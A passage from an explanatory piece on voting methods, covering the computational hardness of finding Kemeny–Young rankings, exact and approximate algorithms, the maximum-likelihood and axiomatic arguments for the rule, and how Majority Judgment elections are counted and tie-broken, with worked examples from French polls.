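| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |
| 15 | 105 | 32,768 | about 1.3 trillion |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 | about 2.4 quintillion |

A spreadsheet can list all the rankings of five candidates. A computer that checks a million rankings a second would need under four seconds for ten candidates, about 15 days for 15, and about 77,000 years for 20.

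Checking every ranking is slow, but there may be no method that is fast in all cases. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny–Young ranking is NP-hard. An algorithm whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the number of candidates would lead to similarly efficient algorithms for a large class of other problems, for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists.

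In 2001 Dwork and colleagues showed that the problem is hard even with four voters. The three-voter case stayed open until July 2026, when Peters and Madarasi independently proved that it is hard too. OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the argument that Peters published, and Peters then simplified it and had it checked in the proof language Lean. With two voters the problem is easy, since either ballot is a best ranking.

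Both proofs start from Max-Cut, the known hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Peters represents each point by six blocks of candidates. Exactly two orders of these blocks produce the least disagreement, one for each group the point could join. Each link adds two more candidates, who cause less disagreement if the ends of the link are in different groups. The best ranking therefore gives the best division of the network, so a fast way to find that ranking would also solve Max-Cut quickly.

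The "three voters" in this result are three very long lists, such as the rankings from three search engines being merged. NP-hardness describes how the work grows with the number of candidates. The number of voters hardly matters once officials have filled in the pairwise table. With five candidates, there are only 120 rankings to compare, even if a million people vote. NP-hardness therefore has no practical effect on counting ballots of the usual length.

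Anyone can add up the support for a published Kemeny–Young ranking, but Madarasi proves that confirming that no other ranking has more support is also hard in general, even with three voters. This difficulty could matter when checking the result of an election with a very long ballot.

The Kemeny–Young ranking is easy to find in some kinds of election, however many candidates there are. If voters' preferences follow a left–right order, as in Black's theorem, the majorities form a ranking that officials can read off the table. Large majorities also help. In a cycle of three, each voter can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the majorities cannot all exceed two thirds of the voters. Madarasi cites a classical result that rules out cycles of any length when every majority is larger than two thirds, and shows that finding the ranking is already hard when every majority is exactly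 two thirds.

### Exact methods

Dynamic programming over subsets avoids checking every ranking by reusing the results for smaller groups of candidates. Ranking candidate x last in a group creates one disagreement each time a voter prefers x to another candidate in the group. The total does not depend on the order of the other candidates, so the least disagreement possible with x last is this total plus the least disagreement for the group without x. The least disagreement for the whole group is the smallest of these sums over all choices of x.

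In the election of 100 voters, the least disagreement is 45 for Ada and Ben, 40 for Ada and Cleo, and 35 for Ben and Cleo. The full ranking has three possible last places:

| Last place | Best order of the other two | Cost of the last place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 40 (Cleo, Ada) | 45 + 35 | 120 |
| Ada | 35 (Cleo, Ben) | 55 + 40 | 130 |
| Cleo | 45 (Ada, Ben) | 60 + 65 | 170 |

With 20 candidates this takes about ten million steps, which is trivial for a computer. But the number of subsets doubles with each extra candidate, and with 30 there are more than a billion to store. *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (Karpinski and Schudy, 2010) reduces the work by starting from a good approximate ranking and running the dynamic programme only on orders close to it.

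Another approach is to write the problem as an integer programme, a standard form for which powerful commercial software exists. For every two candidates i and j, let xᵢⱼ be 1 if i finishes above j and 0 if not. Young states the programme as follows:

- maximise the sum of N(i, j) × xᵢⱼ over all ordered pairs;
- xᵢⱼ + xⱼᵢ = 1 for every pair, so that one of the two finishes higher;
- xᵢⱼ + xⱼₖ + xₖᵢ ≤ 2 for every three candidates in either direction, so that no three of them form a cycle.

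In Condorcet's example, respecting all three majorities would make the last sum equal to 3, which the programme forbids. Ruling out cycles of three also rules out longer ones. The number of these conditions rises from 240 for ten candidates to 323,400 for 100. The software usually begins by allowing fractions between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. If the solution contains only whole numbers, it is a best ranking. If not, it still gives an upper limit on any ranking's support, which the software uses to discard groups of rankings without examining them.

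Much of the recent progress comes from making the problem smaller. If the candidates can be divided into two blocks so that everyone in the first beats everyone in the second, every best ranking puts the whole first block above the second, by the same argument about swapping neighbours that puts a Condorcet winner on top. Officials can then rank the blocks separately, or ignore everyone outside the top block if they want only a winner. If ten minor candidates had entered Condorcet's election and each had lost to a, b and c, there would be more than six billion rankings of the 13 candidates, but officials would still need to compare only the six rankings of a, b and c to find the winner.

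One can also settle the order of some single pairs in advance. Suppose that most voters prefer x to y, but some ranking puts y above x, with other candidates in between. Moving x up to just above y, or y down to just below x, gains the margin of x over y and loses at most the margins of the majorities it newly overrules. If the gain is certain to be larger than the loss, no best ranking can put y above x.

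This solves Young's 25-voter example without comparing any complete rankings:

1. The majority for c over d has a margin of 11. If d were above c, moving d down below c could overrule only d's victory over b, which has a margin of 3. So c finishes above d.
2. The majority for b over c has a margin of 7. Moving b up could overrule only the same victory of d over b. So b finishes above c.
3. The majorities for a over c and a over d have margins of 5 and 9. Moving a up could overrule only b's victory over a, by 1. So a finishes above both.
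4. Because b is above c and c is above d, neither c nor d can stand between a and b if a is the higher. Swapping a and b would then gain 1 and lose nothing. So b finishes above a, and the ranking is b, a, c, d.

The ranking overrides the majority for d over b, although no one tests that pair directly. Phung and Hamel use a stronger version of this test, which takes a weighted average of the two moves and is repeated as more pairs become certain. In their example with eight candidates, the test settles 24 of the 28 pairs, and the other four are exact ties.

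They then combined settled pairs, blocks and the integer programme, and used a MacBook Air to test the combination on more than 5,300 sets of real rankings. Each set had at least 20 candidates and at least one block of three or more still to be ordered. The solver exceeded its five-minute limit on only four sets. Among sets with 20 to 80 candidates, the six with the least agreement between voters took 0.28 seconds on average, compared with 4.4 seconds for a commercial solver that used blocks but no settled pairs. Among sets with more than 320 candidates, those with the least agreement took about 3.5 seconds.

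Random ballots make the ranking harder to find. Phung and Hamel also simulated 2,400 elections with 100 candidates, and the four that could not be solved in the time allowed all had five voters whose rankings were close to random. Romano and colleagues, who also allow ties in the result, still consider exact methods computationally demanding for a few hundred candidates when voters disagree strongly. No public election for a single office comes close to these conditions. Rounding in commercial solvers is more relevant to officials, because on awkward problems it can lead to a ranking slightly short of the best. The test for settling pairs avoids this because it needs only whole numbers.

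### Approximations

For very long lists, people often accept a ranking that is close to the best. Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, list the guarantees for some quick methods. Spearman's footrule measures the distance between two rankings by how many places each candidate moves, and the ranking that minimises it has at most twice the least possible disagreement. Copeland's method, which ranks candidates by their number of pairwise victories, gives at most four times the least disagreement. Ranking candidates by their total pairwise votes gives at most five times the least disagreement, and *Efficient Dynamic Rank Aggregation* (2025) notes that this method is close to the one Borda proposed. Of these three, only Copeland's method always puts a Condorcet winner first.

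Such guarantees are too weak for choosing a winner. In the election of 100 voters, the least disagreement is 120, so a method guaranteed to return at most twice the minimum could return any ranking with up to 240. The worst of the six rankings has 180, so the guarantee would hold even if the method put Cleo last.

An approximation can also come very close to the minimum number of disagreements and still elect the wrong candidate. In Young's example, a has 44 pairwise votes in total, b has 40, c has 37 and d has 29. Ranking by these totals gives a, b, c, d, which has 61 disagreements, against a minimum of 60, but elects a instead of b. Counting pairwise victories leaves a and b tied with two each. Elkind and Shah prove a twofold guarantee for a simple rule of Tideman's, which adds up the margins of each candidate's defeats and elects the candidate with the smallest sum. In Young's example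 the sum is 1 for a and 3 for b, so this rule also elects a.

Many of the other quick methods start from random choices, and Romano and colleagues point out that repeated runs can produce different rankings from the same ballots. That may be acceptable for search results, but an election recount has to give the same winner as the first count unless someone finds an error in the ballots or arithmetic.

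## Why minimise pairwise disagreement

There are two main arguments for Kemeny–Young. The first, which goes back to Condorcet, is that if we treat votes as evidence about which candidates are really better, the Kemeny–Young ranking is the one most likely to be correct. The second is a proof that only Kemeny–Young has all of a set of properties that a good rule ought to have.

### Votes as evidence

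Condorcet thought that the purpose of voting was to find out what is best for society, and that voters who disagree about this are making mistakes. Young illustrates the reasoning with 100 voters choosing between a and b, where each voter is right 60% of the time. Suppose 55 choose a and 45 choose b. If a is better, 55 voters were right, and the probability of these votes is 0.6^55 × 0.4^45. If b is better, only 45 were right, and the probability is 0.6^45 × 0.4^55. The first number is about 58 times the second, so a is much more likely to be the better choice. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the answer that makes the observed votes most probable.

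The same reasoning works for rankings. Suppose that one ranking of the candidates is correct, that each voter orders each pair correctly with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that all these judgements are independent. Let M be the total number of pairwise votes and s the support of a ranking r. If r is correct, the s votes that agree with it are right and all the others are wrong. The likelihood of r is therefore proportional to

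p^s × (1 − p)^(M − s) = (1 − p)^M × (p/(1 − p))^s.

The likelihood rises with s because the factor (1 − p)^M is the same for every ranking and p/(1 − p) is greater than 1. So the ranking with the most support is the most likely to be correct for any p between 1/2 and 1.

The value of p does affect how much confidence the result deserves. In the election of 100 voters, the best ranking agrees with 10 more pairwise votes than the next best. If p is 0.6, the best ranking is 58 times as likely as the next. If p is 0.51, it is only about one and a half times as likely.

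### How realistic are the assumptions?

Voters who fill in a ranked ballot cannot judge every pair independently, because independent judgements can form a cycle, which a ranked ballot does not allow. With three candidates, this would happen with probability p(1 − p), or 24% if p is 0.6. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) describes a model in which a voter whose judgements form a cycle starts again. Each disagreement with the correct ranking still makes a ballot less likely by the same factor, so the Kemeny–Young ranking is still the most likely. This model, known as the Mallows model, is a little more realistic than the original, since with three candidates and p at 0.6, voters order neighbouring candidates correctly 60% of the time and the best and worst candidates 66% of the time.

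The assumption that voters are equally competent is easy to drop if one knows how good each voter's judgement is. Young imagines a central bank committee on which A and B have been right about interest rates 90% of the time, and C, D and E 60% of the time. Giving everyone one vote puts too little weight on A and B's judgement, but ignoring the other three loses useful information. The best weight for a member who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which gives A and B about 5.4 times as much weight as each of the others. A and B together can outvote the rest, and so can either of them with any two of the other three. Officials can use the same weights in Kemeny–Young by multiplying each voter's pairwise votes by them. In a public election nobody knows these probabilities, and few people would accept unequal votes if they did. One vote each is a principle of political equality there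 and doesn't depend on how competent voters are.

Independence between voters is harder to defend, because people follow the same parties and read the same news. Suppose 100 voters fall into ten groups of ten, and everyone in a group copies one newspaper. A majority of 60 to 40 is then six newspapers against four. If each newspaper is right 60% of the time, the odds that the majority is right are 2.25 to 1, compared with more than 3,000 to 1 for 100 independent voters. The most likely ranking stays the same if the groups are equal in size, but if some are larger, the newspapers with the most readers get too much weight. Conitzer (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, shows that if votes need not be independent, every voting rule is the maximum likelihood rule for some pattern of errors, so the argument could justify any rule.

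The biggest assumption is that a correct ranking exists. Young finds this reasonable when people share an aim but disagree about how to achieve it, as when a company's directors look for the chief executive who will make the most profit. But Young accepts that many disagreements come from differences in values, and Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* that assuming a true ranking may be a fundamental mistake in such cases. Elections for public office involve both kinds of disagreement. For example, most voters want a competent mayor, but they disagree about what the mayor should do.

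Sometimes the ballots fit the Mallows model badly. The correct ranking should be the most common one on the ballots, and rankings should become rarer the further they are from it. If Cleo, Ada, Ben were correct and p were 0.6, the model predicts that about 28 of the 100 voters would submit that ranking and about 13 would submit Ben, Cleo, Ada. The actual numbers are 15 and 35. These voters look much more like two opposed camps with a small group between them than like 100 people making random mistakes about the same question. Many centre squeezes probably look like this, so the statistical argument may be weakest in the elections where Kemeny–Young and IRV choose different winners.

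*Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, by Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia, shows that many voting rules, including plurality, are maximum likelihood rules for some pattern of independent errors. IRV very nearly qualifies, but it needs some errors to be infinitely less likely than others unless the number of voters has an upper limit. The statistical case for Kemeny–Young therefore depends on voters making roughly the kind of errors that Condorcet described.

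### The most likely ranking and the most likely winner

According to Young (1990), in *Condorcet's theory of voting*, Condorcet thought a voting rule should choose the candidate most likely to be best. That candidate may not be the one at the top of the most likely ranking. The likelihood that candidate a is best is the sum of the likelihoods of all the rankings that put a first. If another candidate heads the single most likely ranking but a heads several that are nearly as likely, a can still be more likely to be best.

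Young's example with four candidates and 25 voters shows the difference. The ranking b, a, c, d has support of 90 and a, b, c, d has 89, but the rankings that put a first have more support on average than those that put b first. The table gives each candidate's chance of being the best, assuming all 24 rankings were equally plausible before the vote.

| Candidate | Total pairwise votes | p = 0.55 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 |
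|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 44 | 45.6% | 42.5% | 30.5% |
| b | 40 | 42.3% | 55.9% | 69.5% |
| c | 37 | 9.8% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |
| d | 29 | 2.3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The most likely ranking is b, a, c, d in all three cases. But if p is below about 0.56, a is more likely than b to be the best candidate.

The totals in the second column are the scores under Borda's rule, which gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked lower on a ballot. When p is very close to one half, the candidate with the highest Borda score is always the most likely to be best. In that case p/(1 − p) equals 1 + e for some tiny e, and the likelihood of a ranking with support s is roughly proportional to 1 + s × e. A candidate's chance of being best then depends on the average support of the rankings with that candidate on top. This average is the candidate's Borda score plus half the votes on all the other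 pairs, and the number of those votes is the same for every candidate. As p grows, the ranking with the most support outweighs all the others, and the candidate at the top of it becomes the most likely to be best.

In a large electorate, this matters only if p is extremely close to one half. If every count in Young's example were 1,000 times as large, a would be more likely than b to be best only if p were within about 0.0001 of one half. But voters who copy each other provide less evidence than the same number of independent voters, so the difference could matter in a large electorate too.

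Borda's rule can also be the right one even when p is not close to one half, if voters make a different kind of error. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives a model in which a voter is twice as likely to rank the best candidate first as second, twice as likely to rank them second as third, and so on. Each Borda point then doubles the likelihood that a candidate is the best, so the candidate with the most points is the most likely to be the best. Borda's rule is therefore a serious alternative to Kemeny–Young for someone who believes there is a correct answer and needs to fill only one seat.

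### A compromise between rankings

Kemeny–Young can also be defended as a compromise between voters who want different things. Its result is a kind of median because it minimises the total distance to the ballots. Kemeny also considered a mean, the ranking that minimises the sum of the squared distances, but did not choose between them.

Young prefers the median, and gives an example with 41 voters. A majority of 21 rank the candidates a, b, c. Another five rank them b, c, a, four rank them c, a, b, and 11 rank them c, b, a. The median is a, b, c, the same as the majority's ranking. The mean is b, a, c, because squaring the distances gives extra weight to the 11 voters whose ranking is the exact reverse of the majority's, and this elects b, their second choice.

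Whether the median or the mean is the better compromise depends on what people want. If 60 voters rank a, b, c and 40 rank c, b, a, the median is a, b, c, and the 40 have no influence on it. The mean is one swap away from a, b, c, which may suit a group that wants everyone to have some effect on a list. But in an election for one seat, most people expect 60 voters who agree completely to decide the result.

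### Young and Levenglick's theorem

The axiomatic argument does not require a correct ranking to exist. In *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1977; journal version 1978), Young and Levenglick prove that Kemeny–Young is the only ranking rule that is neutral, consistent and Condorcet, in the technical senses of those terms.

A neutral rule treats all candidates alike. If every voter swapped Ada and Ben on their ballot, the two would swap places in the result. A rule that breaks ties alphabetically is not neutral.

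Consistency, which later writers often call reinforcement, requires that if two groups of voters separately arrive at the same ranking, the rule also gives that ranking when their ballots are counted together. For example, if the House and the Senate each rank three proposals a, b, c, the two chambers voting as one body must do so too. If there are ties, the combined result must consist of exactly the rankings that won in both groups. Kemeny–Young is consistent because a ranking's total support is the sum of its support in each group, so a ranking with the most support in both groups also has the most overall.

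This guarantee covers rankings but not winners. Suppose that Condorcet's 60 voters make up one district, where the Kemeny–Young ranking is b, c, a. In a second district, 11 voters rank b, a, c and ten rank a, b, c, so the result there is b, a, c. Both districts elect b, but the merged count is different:

| Contest | First district | Second district | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 33 to 27 | 10 to 11 | 43 to 38 |
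| a against c | 25 to 35 | 21 to 0 | 46 to 35 |
| b against c | 42 to 18 | 21 to 0 | 63 to 18 |

Together the two districts elect a, who beats both rivals. This does not break the consistency condition, because the districts' rankings differed in the lower places. Voters who care only about the winner may still find it hard to accept. Young and Levenglick prove that such cases can arise under every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner. Among rules that treat all voters and all candidates alike, only those that award points for each place on the ballot, such as Borda's rule and plurality, are consistent about winners.

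The Condorcet condition in the theorem requires more than electing the Condorcet winner. If x is ranked directly above y, a majority must not prefer y to x, and if voters are evenly split between them, swapping the two must give another winning ranking. In the election of 100 voters, the ranking Cleo, Ben, Ada fails this condition even though Cleo is first, because a majority prefers Ada to Ben. In Young's 25-voter example, the ranking b, a, c, d passes even though a majority prefers d to b, because the condition applies only to adjacent candidates. Lederer (2024) notes in *Bivariate Scoring Rules* that other writers often misstate the theorem by requiring only that the Condorcet winner come first.

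The proof first shows that only the margins in the pairwise counts can matter. If two elections have the same margins, adding to both a group of voters who exactly cancel those margins makes every pair tie and every ranking equally good. Consistency then requires the two elections to have the same result. Under a weaker Condorcet condition, which says only that a candidate who ties with everyone can go anywhere in the ranking, three rules remain possible: Kemeny–Young, Kemeny–Young with its rankings reversed, and a rule that declares every ranking tied. The full condition eliminates the last two.

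### Local independence of irrelevant alternatives

Young later proved a second theorem, which replaces the Condorcet condition with one about candidates who join or leave the race. Ideally, the order of two candidates would depend only on how voters compare those two. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Kenneth Arrow proved that no reasonable rule satisfies it when there are more than two candidates. Young's weaker version, local independence, requires only that if a group of candidates occupies consecutive places in the result, removing everyone else leaves the order within the group unchanged. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) states the condition more simply: removing the candidate in first or last place must not change the order of the others.

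In Condorcet's 60-voter example, the Kemeny–Young ranking is b, c, a. If a is removed, b stays ahead of c, by 42 to 18, and if b is removed, c stays ahead of a, by 35 to 25, as local independence requires. If c is removed, a moves ahead of b, by 33 to 27. Local independence allows this because c was ranked between them.

Young proves that Kemeny–Young is the only rule that is locally independent, consistent and neutral, treats all voters alike, and puts x above y whenever every voter does. IRV is not locally independent. In the 100-voter election, ranking the candidates by how long they survived gives Ada, Ben, Cleo, but if Ada withdrew, Cleo would beat Ben by 65 to 35. Under Kemeny–Young, the runner-up is always the candidate who would have won if the winner had not run, which is useful if the winner dies or declines the office.

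Borda's rule fails too, and Young uses this to argue against it. In an example with 100 voters, a beats b by 51 to 49 and c by 54 to 46, and b beats c by 68 to 32. With only these three in the race, Borda's rule ranks them b, a, c, with 117, 105 and 78 points. Political strategists then add d, e and f, who each lose to a, b and c. The Borda ranking becomes c, a, b, d, e, f, so c goes from last place to first without any voter changing how they rank a, b and c. Kemeny–Young elects a with or without d, e and f in the race.

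Condorcet had made a similar objection, in an example with 81 voters. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, but Paul wins under Borda's rule by 109 points to Peter's 101. Any other points system that gives more for first place than for second also puts Paul ahead, because Paul has 39 first places and 31 second places, Peter has 31 first places and 39 second places, and each comes last on 11 ballots.

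Young concludes that nobody can manipulate Kemeny–Young by adding inferior candidates. This holds for candidates who finish below all the serious contenders, as d, e and f do, but other losing candidates can be spoilers when there is a cycle. In Condorcet's example, a would beat b by 33 to 27 if they were the only candidates, but adding c makes b the winner.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems are about complete rankings, but an election for one seat needs only a winner. When there is a Condorcet winner, every Condorcet rule elects that candidate, so the theorems help to choose between such rules only when there is a cycle, which is rare in public elections. The first theorem assumes something stronger than the principle that a Condorcet winner should win, so it will not persuade anyone who rejects that principle.

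Kemeny–Young also gives every pair on a ballot the same weight, so a voter's preference between their first and second choices counts as much as the one between their ninth and tenth. Lederer studies a family of rules, including Kemeny–Young and Borda's rule, that can weight pairs by their positions on the ballot. In one example, three voters rank a, b, c, d, two rank b, c, d, a, and two rank c, d, a, b, and the group has to rank only a, b and c. Kemeny–Young gives a, b, c. A rule that gives much more weight to pairs of candidates who are far apart on the ballot gives the reverse, c, b, a, as does Borda's rule if it still counts the points for beating d.

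Within this family, Lederer shows that equal weights follow from requiring the result to depend only on how voters rank the available candidates. Suppose two voters put a and b in the same two places on their ballots, but one prefers a and the other prefers b. Their votes between a and b cancel out. If the first voter moves a and b to other places but still prefers a, the votes must still cancel out, because neither voter's preference between the two has changed. The new places must therefore carry the same weight as the old ones. People who think a wide gap on the ballot is evidence of a strong preference will want to reject this requirement.

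Other recent work changes the measure of disagreement. Aveni, Crippa and Principi (2024), in *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance*, give an axiomatic basis for distances that can treat the top and bottom of a ranking differently from the middle. Neutrality and consistency alone do not lead to Kemeny–Young. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) keeps both but replaces the Condorcet condition with others, and arrives at Kemeny's mean instead of the median.

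*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) studies a version of Kemeny–Young that counts disagreements over larger sets of candidates as well as pairs. A voter disagrees with a ranking on a set if the voter's favourite in that set is not the candidate the ranking places highest. This version is still neutral and consistent, but it can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. In the election of 100 voters, including the set of all three candidates adds 75 disagreements to the rankings headed by Cleo, who has 25 first choices, and 60 to those headed by Ada. Cleo still wins, but the lead over Ada's best ranking shrinks from 20 to 5. If six of the ten voters who rank Cleo, Ben, Ada had put Ben ahead of Cleo, Ada would win with 206 disagreements to Cleo's 207, even though Cleo would still beat Ada by 60 to 40 and Ben by 59 to 41. FairVote's view that a winner needs a solid base of first choices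 would support this version, but anyone who thinks the Condorcet winner should always win has a reason to count only pairs.

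## Counting a Majority Judgment election

Kemeny–Young uses only the order of the candidates on each ballot, whereas Majority Judgment works from the grades that voters give them.

### The ballot

In 2007, voters in three precincts of Orsay, a suburb of Paris, tried a Majority Judgment ballot just after casting their official votes in the first round of the presidential election. As Balinski and Laraki (2011) describe in *Election by Majority Judgment*, the ballot listed the 12 candidates and asked voters to complete a sentence about each as a possible president: "I judge, in conscience, that this candidate would be". The choices were Excellent, Very Good, Good, Acceptable, Poor and To Reject. French schools use all but the last of these grades, so voters knew the words, although critics doubt that all voters mean the same thing by them.

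The wording of the question can change the result. In *Judge*, Balinski and Laraki cite polls from March 2007 in which 60% of respondents thought the centrist François Bayrou would make a good president, but only 28% personally wanted him to win. Bayrou led both main rivals, Nicolas Sarkozy and Ségolène Royal, when pollsters asked who would be a good president, and trailed both when they asked whom people wanted to win. The ballot therefore has to state the same question for every voter.

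Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, recommend five to seven grades for large electorates. At Orsay, where six grades were available, only 14% of voters used all six and only 13% used three or fewer, which suggests that six were enough and three would have been too few. A third of the voters gave their highest grade to more than one candidate. With two grades, the method becomes approval voting. Expert juries may need a longer scale than the public. When a wine competition near Bordeaux tried five grades, 97% of the judges' grades fell in only three of them (Balinski and Laraki, 2007, *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*).

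The rules must also specify how to treat blanks, because every candidate needs the same number of grades. At Orsay a blank counted as To Reject, as stated on the ballot. There was about one blank for every two ballots, and obscure candidates had more of them. Frédéric Nihous, who stood for the hunters' party, got no grade from 7.2% of voters, compared with 1.7% for Sarkozy. Counting blanks as To Reject makes it harder for little-known candidates to do well, but leaving them out of the count could be worse. If ten of 100 voters graded an unknown candidate Excellent and the other 90 left the grade blank, the candidate's median would be Excellent, so ten people could decide the election.

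### Finding the majority grade

Officials begin by counting how many voters gave each grade to each candidate. Precincts can do this separately and then add their tables together. For the election of 100 voters, the table is:

| Candidate | Excellent | Very Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Reject | Majority grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 35 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 40 | Good |
| Cleo | 25 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 40 | 0 | Fair |
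| Ada | 0 | 15 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 45 | Fair |

Laraki (2022), in *Electoral reform*, defines a candidate's majority grade as the highest grade that an absolute majority approves, meaning more than half the voters gave the candidate that grade or a better one. To find it, officials start with the candidate's number of Excellents and add the count for each lower grade in turn until the total passes half the voters. Ben's total reaches 60 at Good. Cleo's is 25 at Good and 60 at Fair, and Ada's is 15 at Good and 55 at Fair. Ben wins because his majority grade, Good, is the highest.

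With an odd number of voters, the majority grade is the median. With an even number, it is the lower of the two middle grades, which for 100 voters is the 51st from the top. If the two differ, only half the voters, not a majority, support the higher one. Balinski and Laraki also want to favour candidates on whom voters agree. If two judges give one skater 10.9 and 9.8 and another 10.5 and 10.2, using the lower middle grade puts the skater with the closer scores ahead, by 10.2 to 9.8.

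Ben is also the Condorcet loser. Of the 65 voters who prefer Cleo to Ben, 40 graded her Poor and him Reject. That one-grade difference counts as a full vote in a pairwise comparison, but a Poor does not help raise Cleo's majority grade above Fair. The same 40 voters, who are Ada's own supporters, provide most of Ada's votes against Ben. They graded her only Fair, so just 15 voters gave her a higher grade.

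### Breaking ties between majority grades

Cleo and Ada both have a majority grade of Fair, so second place depends on a tie-break. Balinski and Laraki's basic method is to remove one majority grade from each tied candidate's list, find the majority grade of what is left, and repeat this until the candidates differ. They illustrate it with the men's short programme at the 2001 Four Continents Figure Skating Championships, where three skaters had a median score of 10.8 from nine judges:

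| Skater | Scores above the median | Median | Scores below the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie | 11.1, 11.1, 11.1, 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8, 10.6, 10.5, 10.5 |
| Honda | 11.2, 11.0, 10.9, 10.9 | 10.8 | 10.7, 10.4, 10.3, 10.3 |
| Weiss | 11.1, 10.9, 10.9, 10.9 | 10.8 | 10.6, 10.6, 10.4, 10.4 |

Removing the middle score of 10.8 leaves Savoie, Honda and Weiss with eight scores each. The lower of the two middle scores is now 10.8 for Savoie, 10.7 for Honda and 10.6 for Weiss, so they finish in that order. Savoie's first "below" score and last "above" score both equal the median. Two candidates can remain tied only if they have exactly the same set of grades. The method removes ten Fairs each from Cleo's and Ada's lists. The eleventh grade is another Fair for Cleo but a Reject for Ada, so Cleo comes second.

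In a large electorate, the majority gauge gives the result with much less work. Let p be the share of voters who gave a candidate more than the majority grade, and q the share who gave less. For two tied candidates, find the largest of their four shares. The candidate it belongs to ranks higher if it is a p and lower if it is a q. For example, 25 voters graded Cleo above Fair and 40 graded her below, while 15 graded Ada above Fair and 45 graded her below. The largest group is the 45 who graded Ada below Fair, so Ada ranks behind Cleo.

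The two methods agree because removing grades works outwards from the middle of each list, so it reaches the largest of the four groups first. Ada's Rejects start at the 56th place from the top, and Cleo's Poors at the 61st. Balinski and Laraki add a plus to the majority grade if p is larger than q, and a minus otherwise. Among candidates with the same majority grade, those with a plus rank above those with a minus. Cleo and Ada are both Fair minus.

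The gauge never reverses the longer method's ranking, but it sometimes leaves a tie. Honda and Weiss each had four scores above 10.8 and four below, so their gauges are identical and only removing grades can separate them. Such ties are mainly a problem for small juries. With about 20 or more voters and about six grades, the gauge had been enough in every use that Balinski and Laraki knew of. Election rules should still include the longer method as a backup, and a way to choose between candidates whose grades are identical.

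### The count in a French poll

Terra Nova, a Paris think tank, sponsored a national poll just before the first round of the 2012 French presidential election. The 993 participants graded ten candidates on a seven-grade scale and also voted in the usual way. Their first choices differed from the official result by up to five percentage points, so Balinski and Laraki used a set of 737 ballots that matched it closely. The table gives the majority gauges for those ballots, with each candidate's share under plurality voting.

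| Candidate | Above majority grade | Majority grade | Below majority grade | Plurality vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Hollande | 45.05% | Good plus | 43.28% | 28.7% |
| François Bayrou | 34.06% | Good minus | 40.71% | 9.1% |
| Nicolas Sarkozy | 49.25% | Fair plus | 39.62% | 27.3% |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 42.47% | Fair plus | 40.43% | 11.0% |
| Nicolas Dupont-Aignan | 40.57% | Poor plus | 33.92% | 1.5% |
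| Eva Joly | 36.77% | Poor minus | 38.53% | 2.3% |
| Philippe Poutou | 26.19% | Poor minus | 45.73% | 1.2% |
| Marine Le Pen | 46.13% | Poor minus | 47.63% | 17.9% |
| Nathalie Arthaud | 24.83% | Poor minus | 49.93% | 0.7% |
| Jacques Cheminade | 48.03% | To Reject | none | 0.4% |

Hollande received 45.05% of his grades at Very Good or better and another 11.67% at Good, so his majority grade is Good. Bayrou's is also Good. The tie-break compares each candidate's share of grades above Good and share below Good. The largest of these four shares is Hollande's 45.05% above Good, so Hollande wins.

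Sarkozy had 363 grades of Good or better. He needed 369 for a majority grade of Good, so his majority grade was Fair. If six of the voters who graded him Fair had graded him Good, his majority grade would have been Good, but he would still have finished third, behind Bayrou. 368 voters would have graded him below Good, compared with 300 for Bayrou.

Bayrou was fifth in the plurality vote and second under Majority Judgment, while Le Pen fell from third to eighth because nearly half the voters gave her the grade To Reject. The poll is more useful as an illustration of the count than as a measure of French opinion, because the participants had nothing at stake and the 737 ballots were not a random sample.

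### Fabre's alternatives

With only six or seven grades, the leading candidates will often have the same majority grade. This happened in the 2012 poll and in the three Orsay precincts, where Bayrou, Royal and Sarkozy all had a majority grade of Good. The tie-break then determines the winner, so the choice of tie-break rule matters a good deal.

Fabre (2020), in *Tie-breaking the Highest Median*, objects that the majority gauge is not continuous, so a tiny change in the shares can greatly change a candidate's position. Hollande had 332 voters above Good and 319 below. If seven of the 332 had graded him below Good, the numbers would have been 325 and 326. The larger share would then have counted against him, and he would have dropped behind Bayrou, who had 251 voters above Good and 300 below.

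Fabre describes three other ways to order candidates with the same median grade, all of which use both p and q:

- The typical judgment uses the difference, p − q.
- The usual judgment divides that difference by the share of voters who gave the median grade itself, (p − q)/(1 − p − q).
- The central judgment compares the relative sizes of the two groups, as in the ratio p/q.

All three would have kept Hollande ahead of Bayrou after those seven changes. Fabre finds the usual judgment particularly appealing because it is continuous. Its score runs from −1, when half the voters gave a grade below the median, to 1, when half gave a grade above it. A candidate whose median grade is about to rise is therefore already at the top of the old grade and enters the new one at the bottom.

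The choice of tie-breaking rule can change the winner. In the 12th precinct, one of the three in Orsay, Royal and Bayrou both had a majority grade of Good plus. Royal had 42.4% of her grades above Good and 40.1% below, while Bayrou had 40.8% above and 31.4% below.

| Tie-break | Royal | Bayrou | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority gauge (largest share) | 42.4% above | 40.8% above | Royal |
| Typical judgment | 2.3 points | 9.4 points | Bayrou |
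| Usual judgment | 0.13 | 0.34 | Bayrou |
| Central judgment | 1.06 | 1.30 | Bayrou |

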